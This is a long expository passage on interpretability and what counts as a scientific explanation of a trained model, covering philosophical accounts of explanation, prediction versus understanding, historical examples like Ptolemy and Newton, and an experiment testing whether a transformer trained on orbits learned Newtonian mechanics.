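# Interpretability and scientific understanding: what counts as an explanation of a trained model

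## Prediction, explanation and understanding: the basic concepts

A trained model is a computer program, today usually a neural network, whose numerical parameters are set by fitting them to data rather than by a programmer. Scientists use trained models to predict things such as the shape of a protein or the presence of a tumour, often very accurately. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how such a model produces its outputs, and also the name for research that aims to increase it. People disagree about how interpretable models used in science need to be, and the disagreement depends on older questions about what an explanation is and what it takes to understand something.

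Google DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. A protein is a chain of these amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it can do. AlphaFold's second version has predicted more than 200 million structures, and Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a high fraction of them are highly accurate. But the output contains no account of how a protein folds into its shape. Chen, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, liken this to skipping to the last scene of a film: "we know how it ends, but we don't know why". Beisbart, however, thinks one could perhaps say that AlphaFold 2 provides an understanding of protein folding. To judge between these views, we need some idea of how such a model is produced and what would count as knowing why.

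### How a network learns, and why it stays opaque

Most of the models at issue learn from examples labelled with the right answers, which is called supervised learning. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, divides it into five parts. Researchers sample a dataset D from a system in the world, S. The dataset consists of pairs (x, y), where x might be a photograph of an animal and y the correct label, "cat" or "dog". The model M computes a function F, which turns any input x into a prediction ŷ. An optimisation procedure O adjusts the parameters of M until the predictions are as close as possible to the correct answers in D, as measured by a formula called the loss function.

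In a neural network the parameters are mostly weights. The network consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies the outputs x₁, x₂, … of the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant b, and applies a fixed non-linear function g to the sum, giving the output g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). Training usually begins with random weights. The optimisation procedure calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, shifts all the weights a little in the better direction, and repeats this many times, so nobody chooses the final values. To test the model, researchers hold back part of the data as a test set and compare the model's outputs with the correct answers for those unseen cases. How well they match is the model's predictive accuracy. This accuracy is specific to the data used, so a good score on one test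 set does not guarantee a good score on cases of a different kind.

Anyone who has a trained network's file can read every weight. There are typically millions of them, and trillions in the largest networks (Buijsman and Durán, 2024, *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*). Yet people who have all these numbers still cannot follow what the network does with them, which philosophers call opacity. Under the usual definition, from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know, at that time, all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. A network may be less opaque to the engineer who built it than to a doctor, and it may become less opaque to both as methods improve.

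Part of the trouble is that the calculation from input to output is too long for a human to work through in a reasonable time. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, point to another problem that more time would not solve, which is that scientists cannot easily match the activity of the units to features they recognise in the data. A single weight in a network usually stands for nothing that anyone can name, unlike the symbols for height and time in the equation for a falling stone. A small decision tree, which sorts cases by a short series of yes-or-no questions, is also learned from data, but a person can follow it from top to bottom.

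### Explaining the model and explaining the phenomenon

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and the thing that explains it the explanans. If someone asks why a window shattered, the shattering is the explanandum and the thrown rock is the explanans. It is easy to confuse two explananda when explaining a trained model.

Suppose a network classifies photographs of moles as harmless or cancerous. A doctor may want to know why the network labelled a photograph as cancerous, and also why the mole became cancerous. "The network responded to the ragged border" could correctly answer the first question but not the second, because a ragged border is a sign of the cancer, not its cause. Buijsman and Durán adopt two terms for this distinction from Srećković and colleagues. A process explanation accounts for the steps that led to a model's prediction, and a phenomenon explanation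 accounts for the thing in the world that the prediction is about. Räz makes the distinction using the five parts listed above. Someone trying to understand the model is asking about F, M or O, while someone trying to understand with the model uses F, M or O to answer a question about the data (D) or the system (S).

The difference between explaining a model and explaining the phenomenon it models matters throughout the debate over interpretability, since a researcher can do the first without making progress on the second. The difference is least sharp in neuroscience, where the units of a network can be taken as simplified nerve cells and the weights as the strength of the connections between them, so an explanation of the network might also be a rough explanation of part of the brain. Even there, Buijsman and Durán advise caution, because changing a few pixels can lead a network to classify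 a panda as a gibbon, and human vision does not fail in that way.

### What makes something an explanation

A field guide to birds can describe a species accurately without explaining anything about it. All the main philosophical accounts of explanation agree that statements can be true and well supported without being explanatory, but they disagree about what else an explanation needs.

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, argue that the missing element is a law of nature. Their first example is a mercury thermometer dipped into hot water. The mercury column drops briefly and then rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the glass expands and the mercury sinks into the extra room. Then the mercury warms too, and it expands much more than glass does. The drop and the rise follow logically from the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about this thermometer.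 Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The explanandum must follow deductively from the explanans, and the explanans must contain general laws that the deduction needs, be testable by experiment or observation, and be true. On their view, a prediction has the same logical form as an explanation and differs only in being derived before the event rather than after it. An accurate forecast that rests on no law is still not an explanation, because it fails the second condition.

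Even when it requires laws, the account counts too many derivations as explanations. *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two of the best-known counterexamples. In the first, we can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this seems to explain the shadow. We can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length, but nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is that tall. In the second, Wesley Salmon's example, a man called John Jones regularly takes birth control pills. His not becoming pregnant follows from the true generalisation that no man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. The flagpole matters most here because the shadow lets us predict the pole's height very accurately without explaining it.

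Salmon, an American philosopher of science, concluded that an explanation has to trace causes. When two billiard balls collide, one explains their movements by following each ball's path to the point where they meet and change each other's course. Salmon proposed that real causal processes can be distinguished from things that merely look like them by their ability to carry a mark. A scratch on a billiard ball stays with the ball as it rolls, whereas a dent that someone makes in a moving shadow vanishes as soon as they stop interfering. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock found that this account fails to identify which properties of a process are relevant to the outcome. A ball carries its momentum and a smear of blue chalk along the same path, and nothing in Salmon's account singles out the momentum as what matters to the collision.

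Biologists rarely have laws to derive anything from. They look instead for mechanisms, which *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting state to a final one. To explain how a car engine turns fuel into motion, for example, one names the pistons, cylinders and other parts and describes what each does to the next. If a step is missing, the explanation has a gap. A drug trial can establish that a drug cures people without revealing anything about its mechanism. Philosophers disagree about how much detail a description of a mechanism needs. Some want as much relevant detail as possible, while others hold that leaving detail out can improve an explanation. The behaviour of gases strongly supports the second view. A complete record of every molecule's path in an expanding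 gas would omit the fact that countless other paths would have led to the same final pressure. A complete printout of a network's weights has a similar shortcoming, since it does not show which weights could have been different without changing the result.

Woodward (1997) starts from this kind of information. He holds that a good explanation lets people answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Hooke's law, which makes a spring's pull proportional to how far it has stretched, explains why a spring stretches when a weight is hung on it, because the law can also be used to work out how far the spring would stretch under a heavier or lighter weight. The questions concern interventions, which are changes someone makes to one factor in such a way that any effect on the outcome runs through that factor alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's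 *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the resulting test for causation: C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E, or the probability of E. By this test, the pills do not cause John Jones's failure to become pregnant, because he would not become pregnant if he stopped taking them. The shadow does not cause the flagpole's height either, because shading the ground does not shorten the pole. Woodward's account also makes explanation a matter of degree. Hooke's law no longer holds once a spring is pulled so far that it breaks, while Newton's law of gravitation holds over a far wider range of changes and so can be used to answer more questions.

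Philip Kitcher instead located explanatory power in the whole body of what science accepts. He held that to explain is to derive many different facts using the same few patterns of argument. For example, the flagpole is ten metres high because somebody made it that length and put it up. The same pattern, which traces a thing's size to how it originated and what has happened to it since, works for mountains, stars and animals. A pattern that derived sizes from shadows would cover far fewer cases and add nothing new, so it would not count as explanatory. Newton's theory is a major example of unification, since it brought falling bodies and orbiting planets under one set of laws. But Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time. One can derive where the planets are now from where they will be next year, using the same few patterns, yet few people would accept that the future positions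 explain the present ones.

None of these accounts is generally accepted. Woodward's is the easiest to apply to trained models, because a researcher can change an input or a weight and observe what follows. Such interventions let the researcher answer what-if questions about the model, but only evidence about the world can show whether the world would respond in the same way.

### Understanding, and whether an explanation has to be true

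Understanding requires someone who understands, whereas an explanation can exist in a text nobody has read. Hempel regarded understanding as merely a psychological by-product of explanation, a view that many philosophers of science, including Henk de Regt, have since rejected. According to Beisbart and Räz, de Regt holds that a person who understands why something happens has certain abilities as well as knowledge, such as being able to anticipate what a theory implies without working through the full derivation.

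Scientific understanding, in the sense that matters for trained models, means grasping why a phenomenon occurs well enough to say what would happen if conditions were different. Suppose two students can both recite the explanation of the thermometer, and their teacher asks what would happen in ice water. One has no idea, while the other sees that the column should rise briefly before it sinks, because the glass will shrink first. Both know the explanation, but only the second has grasped it, in the sense of seeing how its parts depend on one another. Philosophers disagree about whether such a grasp is more than knowledge, and Stephen Grimm has argued that understanding is a kind of knowledge. A person can also understand a whole subject, and this broader kind of understanding may not require explanations at all. Beisbart and Räz suspect that interpretability is closer to this broader kind,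 because people want to ask more than why-questions about a trained model.

Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation must be true. They rejected a weaker rule, which required only that the evidence strongly support it, because an account could then be a correct explanation in one century and stop being one in the next, when new evidence came in. They found it more natural to say that such an account had never been correct. Taken strictly, their condition rules out one of their own examples, the derivation of Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's law of gravitation, because general relativity has shown that Newton's law is not exactly true.

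Scientists also use statements they know to be false. A teacher explaining how long a brick takes to reach the ground will usually assume there is no air. Michael Strevens, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, holds that such falsehoods do no harm as long as they concern factors that make no difference to what is being explained. In the brick example, the false assumption even helps to show that the air does not matter. The same assumption would ruin an explanation of a feather's fall. Whether a falsehood does harm therefore depends on what one is trying to explain. This also applies to trained models, where people often explain a complicated network with a simpler stand-in. Räz identifies two threats to the objectivity of such explanations, the loss of truth and too much dependence on who is asking, and does not think anyone can avoid either completely.

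Statisticians also distinguish explaining from predicting. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman described one culture that assumes a model of how nature produced the data and estimates its parameters, and another that treats nature's mechanism as unknown and judges an algorithm by how well it predicts. Galit Shmueli argued in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) that testing a causal theory and forecasting new cases call for different choices at every stage of an analysis. A model that is better for explaining can be worse for predicting. When data are few or noisy, a model that leaves out a real cause may predict more accurately than one that includes it, because estimating each extra parameter adds error.

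## The argument that science needs more than accurate predictions

Scientists who worry about opaque models mostly accept that the predictions are useful. They object that science should provide understanding as well, and that a model nobody can follow will not provide it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Science aims to understand phenomena as well as to predict them.
2. A model can predict a phenomenon accurately without giving anyone an understanding of it.
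3. People can understand a phenomenon through a model only if they can follow how the model works.
4. People cannot follow how the most accurate trained models work.

If all four premises are true, scientists who rely on those models alone will miss one of the aims of science. That wouldn't mean they should stop using them, since they could take predictions from an opaque model and look for understanding elsewhere. Few people dispute that the largest networks are currently opaque, although interpretability research may change that. The other premises are more controversial.

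### What a perfect predictor would lack

The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding* (2019) recounts the physicist David Deutsch's argument that scientists would still need theories, and not just for entertainment, if they had an oracle that could predict the outcome of any experiment. They would still have to know which experiments to ask about. Engineers who described a new bridge to the oracle could learn that it would collapse, but not why, or how to improve it. Deutsch adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, which we consult by doing experiments, and that we still need explanations.

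The engineers could still use a perfect oracle to improve their design. They could ask about the same bridge with thicker cables, then with a lighter deck, and keep whatever helped. With a computer, they could submit a million such questions overnight. Each answer would show what would happen if one thing changed, which is the what-if information that Woodward takes explanations to provide. But the engineers would get these answers one at a time, with no way to predict an answer before asking.

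De Regt counts this ability to anticipate results as part of understanding. He and the philosopher Dennis Dieks use it to test whether a theory is intelligible, and they deny that an oracle's predictions amount to a theory. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, gives the example of a simple model of a nerve cell in the visual system. Anyone who knows the model can tell in advance that more light on the region that excites the cell will produce a stronger response. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, use the same test. They add that if a computer found the best material yet for storing energy, the discovery might revolutionise batteries, but they would not count it as understanding unless chemists could use the underlying principles in other contexts.

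Trained models are far from perfect oracles, and their answers to what-if questions can be wrong. A network fitted to records of what happened may contain no information about what would happen if someone intervened. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites large networks trained on gene activity in single cells. In tests, these networks predicted the effects of disturbing a cell no better than simpler methods did.

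A model can also fit the data without identifying the causes. In *Simulating is not always understanding*, Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) show this with two models of cell division in frog embryos, neither of which is a neural network. The activity of a protein complex rises and falls regularly, and the cells divide in time with it. The detailed model follows the individual chemical reactions and has 13 free parameters, or numbers the modellers can adjust. The simpler model replaces many of the reactions with an experimentally measured response curve, leaving three free parameters. Both models reproduce the rhythm. Gelens and colleagues then tried many combinations of the rates at which the cell makes and destroys one of the proteins. By adjusting the other 11 parameters, they could make the detailed model produce the correct timing with about 85% of the combinations. The simpler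 model could do so with only about 2%. The detailed model's success is therefore almost no evidence about the real rates. Its predictions are robust because most of its parameters hardly affect them, and for the same reason a correct prediction is poor evidence about the mechanism.

This is good evidence that scientists can predict something accurately without understanding it. It does not rule out that complicated models can lead to understanding, and Gelens and colleagues say that the very detailed simulations of whole cells may yet do so if biologists analyse them thoroughly enough.

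### Ptolemy and Newton

The standard historical example comes from astronomy. In the second century, Ptolemy modelled each planet as moving on a small circle, or epicycle, whose centre moves along a larger circle around a point near the earth. Astronomers used versions of this model for more than a thousand years. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* claims that predictions barely improved when Newton's theory took over. On this account, Newton's advance was compression, because a single law covered every orbit, falling apples and the tides.

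The claim about accuracy leaves out Johannes Kepler, who replaced the circles with ellipses in the early 1600s. His planetary tables were far more accurate than Ptolemy's, decades before Newton published. Kepler's ellipses make a fair comparison with Newton's law because the two predict nearly the same positions for the planets but differ greatly in what people can do with them.

Newton's law states that two bodies of masses M and m at a distance r attract each other with a force GMm/r², where G is a constant. The moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the earth as an apple on a tree, so the earth should accelerate it 60², or 3,600, times less. An apple falls 4.9 metres in its first second, so the moon should fall about 1.4 millimetres away from a straight line each second, which matches its orbit. Newton's law therefore explains both the moon's orbit and the apple's fall, while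 Kepler's ellipses don't connect the two.

We can also use the same law to work out how planets that do not exist would move. Keeping a body of mass m in a circular orbit of radius r and period T takes a force of 4π²mr/T². Setting this equal to the sun's pull gives T² = 4π²r³/GM, where M is the sun's mass. A planet four times as far from the sun as the earth would therefore take eight years to complete an orbit, because 4³ = 64 = 8². Kepler had already found that T² is proportional to r³, but Newton's formula also shows how the period would change if the sun were heavier. An astronomer using Ptolemy's scheme would have to observe the new planet for years before fitting any circles to its motion.

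Knowing what an orbit depends on also helps people find mistakes and decide where to look next. By the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that place. An astronomer using epicycles could have adjusted a circle or added another until the error disappeared, because enough circles can reproduce almost any path. A flexible trained model can fit a discrepancy in the same way. Understanding what an orbit depends on doesn't guarantee the right diagnosis, though. Mercury was also straying slightly, and Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet to account for it. No such planet exists, and Einstein showed in 1915 that the fault lay in Newton's law.

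The example supports the second premise, that prediction can succeed without understanding. A modern counterpart is a network that predicts simulated orbits very accurately without having learned a single law of gravitation. The original example also shows that understanding is useful. Even someone who cared only about predictions would have reason to want Newton's law, because it led to predictions that nobody could have made without it.

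### Prediction as the goal of science

Hong Qin, of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, thinks that "the ultimate goal of any scientist is prediction". SciTechDaily's *New Machine Learning Theory Raises Questions About the Very Nature of Science* (2021) reports that Qin trained a computer program on the recorded orbits of the five planets from Mercury to Jupiter and the dwarf planet Ceres. The program then accurately predicted other orbits in the solar system without using Newton's laws. Qin concedes that someone who could predict orbits this way would in a sense understand less than someone who knew Newton's laws, but he says that from a practical point of view they would achieve just as much.

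Planets are an awkward example for this argument because Newton's law has proved so useful in practice. The program also relied on theory. Joshua Burby, a physicist and former student of Qin's, explains that Qin built in a general principle about how physical systems behave, which is why the program needed so few examples. Qin's position is more convincing for the plasma in fusion experiments, a gas so hot that electrons have come loose from their atoms. He says physicists there do not always know which laws or equations govern the process they are studying. In those cases, a prediction made without a theory may be the only one available.

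Physicists looking for the Higgs boson at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used machine learning to separate its rare traces from more common events that look similar. Malone writes in *AI's black box problem* that without machine learning they would have needed between 15% and 125% more data to reach the same sensitivity. But they already knew from theory what to look for, and the trained models helped them test that existing explanation.

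Predictions can also lead to theories. The materials theorist David Srolovitz said in *A panel discussion on AI for science* that he used to regard AI as anti-scientific because it often provided answers without understanding. He changed his mind when he saw that a large number of trustworthy answers can hint at where to look for a theory, much as simulations let theorists see the answer first.

A more cynical argument for Qin's view concerns money. The Transmitter compares the budget of the US National Endowment for the Arts, around $200 million a year, with the more than $50 billion of the two main American agencies that fund research. Most taxpayers would probably be content with cures that came without understanding, since the beauty of understanding is not why the public spends 250 times as much on science. In Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), Christopher Kempes and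 David Krakauer answer that usefulness is a good reason to invest in science but a poor account of what science means. They point out that more people play chess now than ever, although computers have long been unbeatable at it. The chess example is a good reason to expect that people will keep wanting to understand nature, but a weaker reason to fund them, because no one depends on chess for medical treatment.

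Qin is right that prediction is sometimes all a scientist needs, but the claim that it is every scientist's goal is much harder to defend. Chirimuuta quotes the planners of the BRAIN Initiative, a large American research programme, who describe understanding how the brain works as the overarching goal of its theory and modelling.

### Whether people have to be able to follow the model

Scientists who want to understand the brain may not need models of it that are easy to follow. Chirimuuta argues that there is now a trade-off between accuracy and understanding in one important class of models, those that represent what groups of nerve cells compute without trying to copy their anatomy.

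One of them dates from 1986, when Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues found how to read the direction of an arm movement from cells in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Each cell fires fastest when the arm moves in one preferred direction. The method adds up rᵢcᵢ over all the cells, where cᵢ is an arrow in the preferred direction of cell i and rᵢ is how far the cell's firing is above its usual rate. The sum points roughly the way the arm is moving. In 2012 David Sussillo and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which feeds its own activity back into itself at every step, for a similar task. Such networks are more accurate, which matters to a paralysed person steering a robotic arm, but nobody can look at one and see how it gets from the firing of the cells to the movement.

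Chirimuuta argues that writing out the network's equations would not solve the problem, because there would be too many terms, combined in complicated ways. In Chirimuuta's account, neuroscientists were once lucky enough to have both accuracy and understanding, because simple models predicted the responses of cells quite well under restricted laboratory conditions. The responses are much less simple when animals see and move more naturally. Chirimuuta limits the claim to models of this kind, not all uses of networks in neuroscience.

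In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner accept that accurate models are often harder to understand, but they reject the inference that people can learn less about the brain from such models. They think people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can anticipate roughly what it will do, answer a wide range of questions about it, and say how to change it. A complicated model might help with all of this if researchers worked to interpret it and combined the results with ordinary experiments, while a simple model might help very little even if they understood it well.

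This reply refutes the idea that greater accuracy must always reduce understanding. For example, the 1986 scheme of arrows is easy to grasp, but Chirimuuta describes it as inaccurate about what the cells do, so someone who has mastered it may understand the scheme better than the brain. (Chirimuuta would answer that understanding often comes from idealisations and does not have to consist of truths.) But Crook and Kästner's argument works only if interpreting the complicated model is feasible. If nobody manages it, or if the findings about the network turn out not to hold for the brain, neuroscientists will have gained only accuracy. The philosopher Emily Sullivan goes further and argues that the obstacle to understanding is missing evidence about how a model relates to the world, rather than opacity.

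*A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) suggests another way around the third premise, which is to aim for AI systems that produce mathematical theories instead of predictions. People could then study and test the theory while ignoring the system's inner workings, just as scientists "need not submit measurements of their brain activity" when they publish. Language models have made this more plausible. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of unpublished research problems, collected by the physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues, that would each take a leading expert about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. Solving a problem within a known theory is easier than proposing a new theory, but physicists can check a solution written in words and equations line by line, even though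 the network that wrote it remains opaque.

So the third premise is false as it stands. People can use a system they cannot follow to learn about a phenomenon, as long as they end up with something they can follow, such as a theory, an experiment or an analysis of the system itself.

### Phenomena with no simple explanation

A short, accurate account of a phenomenon may not always exist. Newton's law and many other equations in physics are short, but the folding of a protein or the activity of a brain may depend on so many factors that every accurate account is enormous. If so, scientists who insist on readable models of these phenomena would have to accept inaccurate ones.

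Anything a network can predict reliably on new cases must contain some pattern, since otherwise the network could do no better than guess. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, makes this more exact with a definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A pattern in data is real if it has a description that is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. But such a description may still be far too long for a person to hold in mind. For example, one that compressed a trillion observations a thousandfold could still contain a billion numbers.

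Scientists often get around this by explaining phenomena at a coarser level. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, note that even when a simulation of the universe follows known laws, it can be hard to explain why galaxies have the shapes they do. Physicists then develop separate, simpler theories of the large-scale behaviour. This works when most of the small details make no difference to the outcome, as with the molecules of a gas. It might fail for a disease that has a slightly different combination of causes in every patient. Researchers have to look for a simple explanation to find out whether one exists, and an accurate network is at least evidence that there is some regularity to find.

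### Who has to understand

If some explanations are too long for people, perhaps a machine could have the understanding instead. Freeborn defends a modest version of this idea. He says a system understands a property of a thing if it contains an internal model that captures real regularities in the thing, stable rules connect the model to the thing, and the system can use the model to predict the property reliably. This definition does not mention consciousness. It allows for degrees of understanding, from none in a network that has only memorised its training examples to a lot in one that captures how the parts of a system depend on each other and predicts well under many conditions.

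Freeborn argues that networks often meet this standard but fall short of what people hope for from science. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. The quantities inside a network seldom correspond to the natural variables of the thing it models, and its competence tends to consist of many pieces that each work locally, with few general principles uniting them. He trained a small network to reproduce a smooth mathematical landscape with a peak and a crater. The network's version resembles the original but consists of flat pieces joined at the edges, whereas a short formula describes the whole landscape exactly. Such a fractured understanding would help explain why networks can beat people at difficult tasks and then fail at easy ones.

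Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, predicts that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He calls this unacceptable, because he sees the whole goal of physics as understanding everything from first principles, and refers to it as the "dystopia of future science". He does not think it is inevitable, since other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, might break the solutions into manageable pieces.

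The two views are largely compatible. Freeborn does not claim that his modest kind of understanding is enough for science, and Krenn and colleagues had already suggested in 2022 that computers might one day become "agents of understanding", able to carry ideas from one phenomenon to another by themselves, though they had found no example at the time. The disagreement is over what would be missing if such a machine existed and people could not follow it. Most of the practical benefits of understanding would remain, because the machine could choose the experiments, correct its own errors and apply its ideas to new problems. But people could not check its reasoning for themselves, and they would lose the understanding itself, which many scientists value for its own sake. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* states this second concern firmly, arguing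 that predictions without human insight might be fine in engineering but that human understanding should remain a core goal of basic science.

There is a little evidence that people can learn from a machine that has surpassed them. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had chess grandmasters solve puzzles chosen to teach ideas used by AlphaZero, the company's chess program. Newsroom America reports that the grandmasters got better at the puzzles and that their comments suggested some explicit understanding of the ideas. It is unclear how complete that understanding was, and science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle.

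### What scientists do in practice

Meanwhile, researchers in many fields have been changing their methods. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched the titles and abstracts of academic publications from 1990 to 2025 for the names of 255 techniques and found 4,945,090 that mentioned at least one. They ignored terms in fields where they could mean something else, such as "neural network" in neuroscience, where it may refer to real nerve cells, and "GPT" in pharmacology, where it is an abbreviation for a liver enzyme.

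They then labelled linear and logistic regression, which give each factor a readable weight, as inference, meaning that researchers use them to learn how a phenomenon works. They labelled neural networks and other complex methods as prediction. In the 1990s, publications mentioning any of the techniques made up less than 2% of every broad area of science. Their share grew steadily until about 2015 and then exponentially. Over the whole period it was 15% in computer science, 6% in engineering, 5% in neuroscience and 3% in medicine. Méndez Isla and colleagues conclude that predictive methods are displacing inferential ones even in health and the social sciences, where researchers have traditionally wanted models they could interpret. They distinguish a wave of neural networks between 2015 and 2021 from a wave after 2022, in which researchers rely on commercial models whose data and inner workings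 they cannot inspect.

These numbers are good evidence of a change in methods but weaker evidence of a change in aims, because the name of a technique doesn't show what it was used for. A hospital can use logistic regression only to forecast which patients will return, and a neuroscientist can study a network to learn about the brain. An abstract may also mention a technique to criticise it.

Whether the change is harmful depends on what the models are for. Gambhir and colleagues sort physics tasks by how much interpretability and explainability each needs. They call a model interpretable if people can understand or approximate how it gets from inputs to outputs, and explainable if people can connect what they learn about that process to established knowledge of the subject. A scientific discovery requires a high degree of both, because physicists must be able to check the result and relate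 it to what they already know. An analysis that other groups must repeat or debug requires interpretability above all.

The requirements are different when physicists train a network as a fast substitute for a slow simulation. The network can remain largely opaque so long as it reproduces the simulation's results, because the simulation already contains the physics. Physicists still need to know where the substitute stops being reliable. Wengenmayr similarly observes in *Artificial Inspiration* that physicists use opaque models mostly where the opacity does not hinder understanding.

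Gambhir and colleagues hold that no scientific goal can do without both properties. But David Sutherland, a physicist at the University of Glasgow, told Malone that he considers reproducible results more important than interpretable models. AlphaFold is also a difficult case, because Gambhir and colleagues list it among models that have neither property, yet biologists plainly find it valuable. They suggest that such models are often better regarded as tools than as scientific models in their own right, though they add that AlphaFold draws partly on biology. Its designers built in the fact that parts of a protein that lie close together tend to have related histories of mutation. The predicted shape isn't enough to explain how a protein folds, but a biologist can use it to look for places where a drug might attach without following how the network arrived at it, as long as there is some way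 to tell when the prediction is likely to be wrong.

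## An experiment: networks that predict orbits without Newton's laws

Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law predict nearly the same positions for the planets, so an accurate forecast doesn't reveal which one the forecaster used. The same is true when the forecaster is a neural network. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict orbits and then tested whether it had learned anything like Newton's law. Orbits suit this test because physicists already know the right answer.

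### Training the network

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded every body's position at intervals of either a week or six months. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's, so every planet in the data moves in a perfect ellipse.

The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 109 million parameters. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Vafa and colleagues used tokens to represent positions instead. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about two million kilometres wide and trained the network to predict which bins the next body would be in. The training data contained 20 billion tokens.

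The network predicted orbits very well in solar systems that were not in the training data. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so a perfect score is 1. A high R² is easy to get here because planets don't move far between observations. Going by the errors that Vafa and colleagues report, guessing that every planet would stay where it was would score about 0.998. But the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of this guess, and still about 1,000 times smaller for predictions 100 steps ahead.

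### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned besides predicting orbits by giving it a few examples of a new task and looking at how it generalised. Many rules fit a few examples, so any learning system has to favour some rules over others. This preference is its inductive bias. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should favour rules that depend on the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Together these make up the physical system's state, which in Newtonian mechanics determines everything that happens next.

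The method is easiest to follow in a simpler case. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) describes a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay" each time, while a listener hears only the calls. The state is the pad the frog is on, so if it starts on the first pad, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" lead to the same state. Researchers can randomly label each pad 0 or 1, then fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on a few sequences of calls, each paired with the label of the pad where it ends. They then check the network's predictions for other sequences, and repeat the process with many different random labelings.

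Vafa and colleagues calculate two scores from these predictions. The first measures whether the network respects the state, and the second whether it distinguishes between states:

R-IB = E[1(f(X; D), f(X′; D)) | φ(X) = φ(X′)]

D-IB = 1 − E[1(f(X; D), f(X′; D)) | φ(X) ≠ φ(X′)]

Here φ(X) is the state that an input X leads to, and f(X; D) is the network's prediction for X after fine-tuning on a small dataset D. The function 1(a, b) equals 1 if a and b are the same and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over pairs of inputs and over datasets. R-IB is how often two inputs with the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB is how often two inputs with different states get different predictions. Both scores are necessary because a network that answered 0 to everything would have a perfect R-IB but would not distinguish any states. Vafa and colleagues report both scores rescaled so that 1 is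 perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

Two planets almost never have exactly the same state, so the orbit experiment used a version of the test designed for continuous quantities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each labelled with a different linear function of the state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. They compared the results with those of a simple model given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

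The inductive bias probe measures what the network does when it has to learn something new. Unlike an ordinary probe, it does not use the network's internal activity. An ordinary probe is a small predictor trained to read a chosen quantity from that activity, and it can find information that the network never uses.

### Five wrong laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. They gave it the correct strength and direction of the force for 1% of the observations of the eight planets in our solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor.

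They also fine-tuned it to predict only the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression to look for a formula that matched its predictions. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes the program they used, PySR, which searches for formulas with an evolutionary algorithm. The program starts with a population of short random formulas. It repeatedly picks a few of them and selects one, usually the one that fits the data best. It then copies that formula with a random change, such as turning a plus sign into a multiplication sign, or crosses it with another formula. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population. Every so often, the program simplifies the algebra and adjusts the constants to improve the fit.

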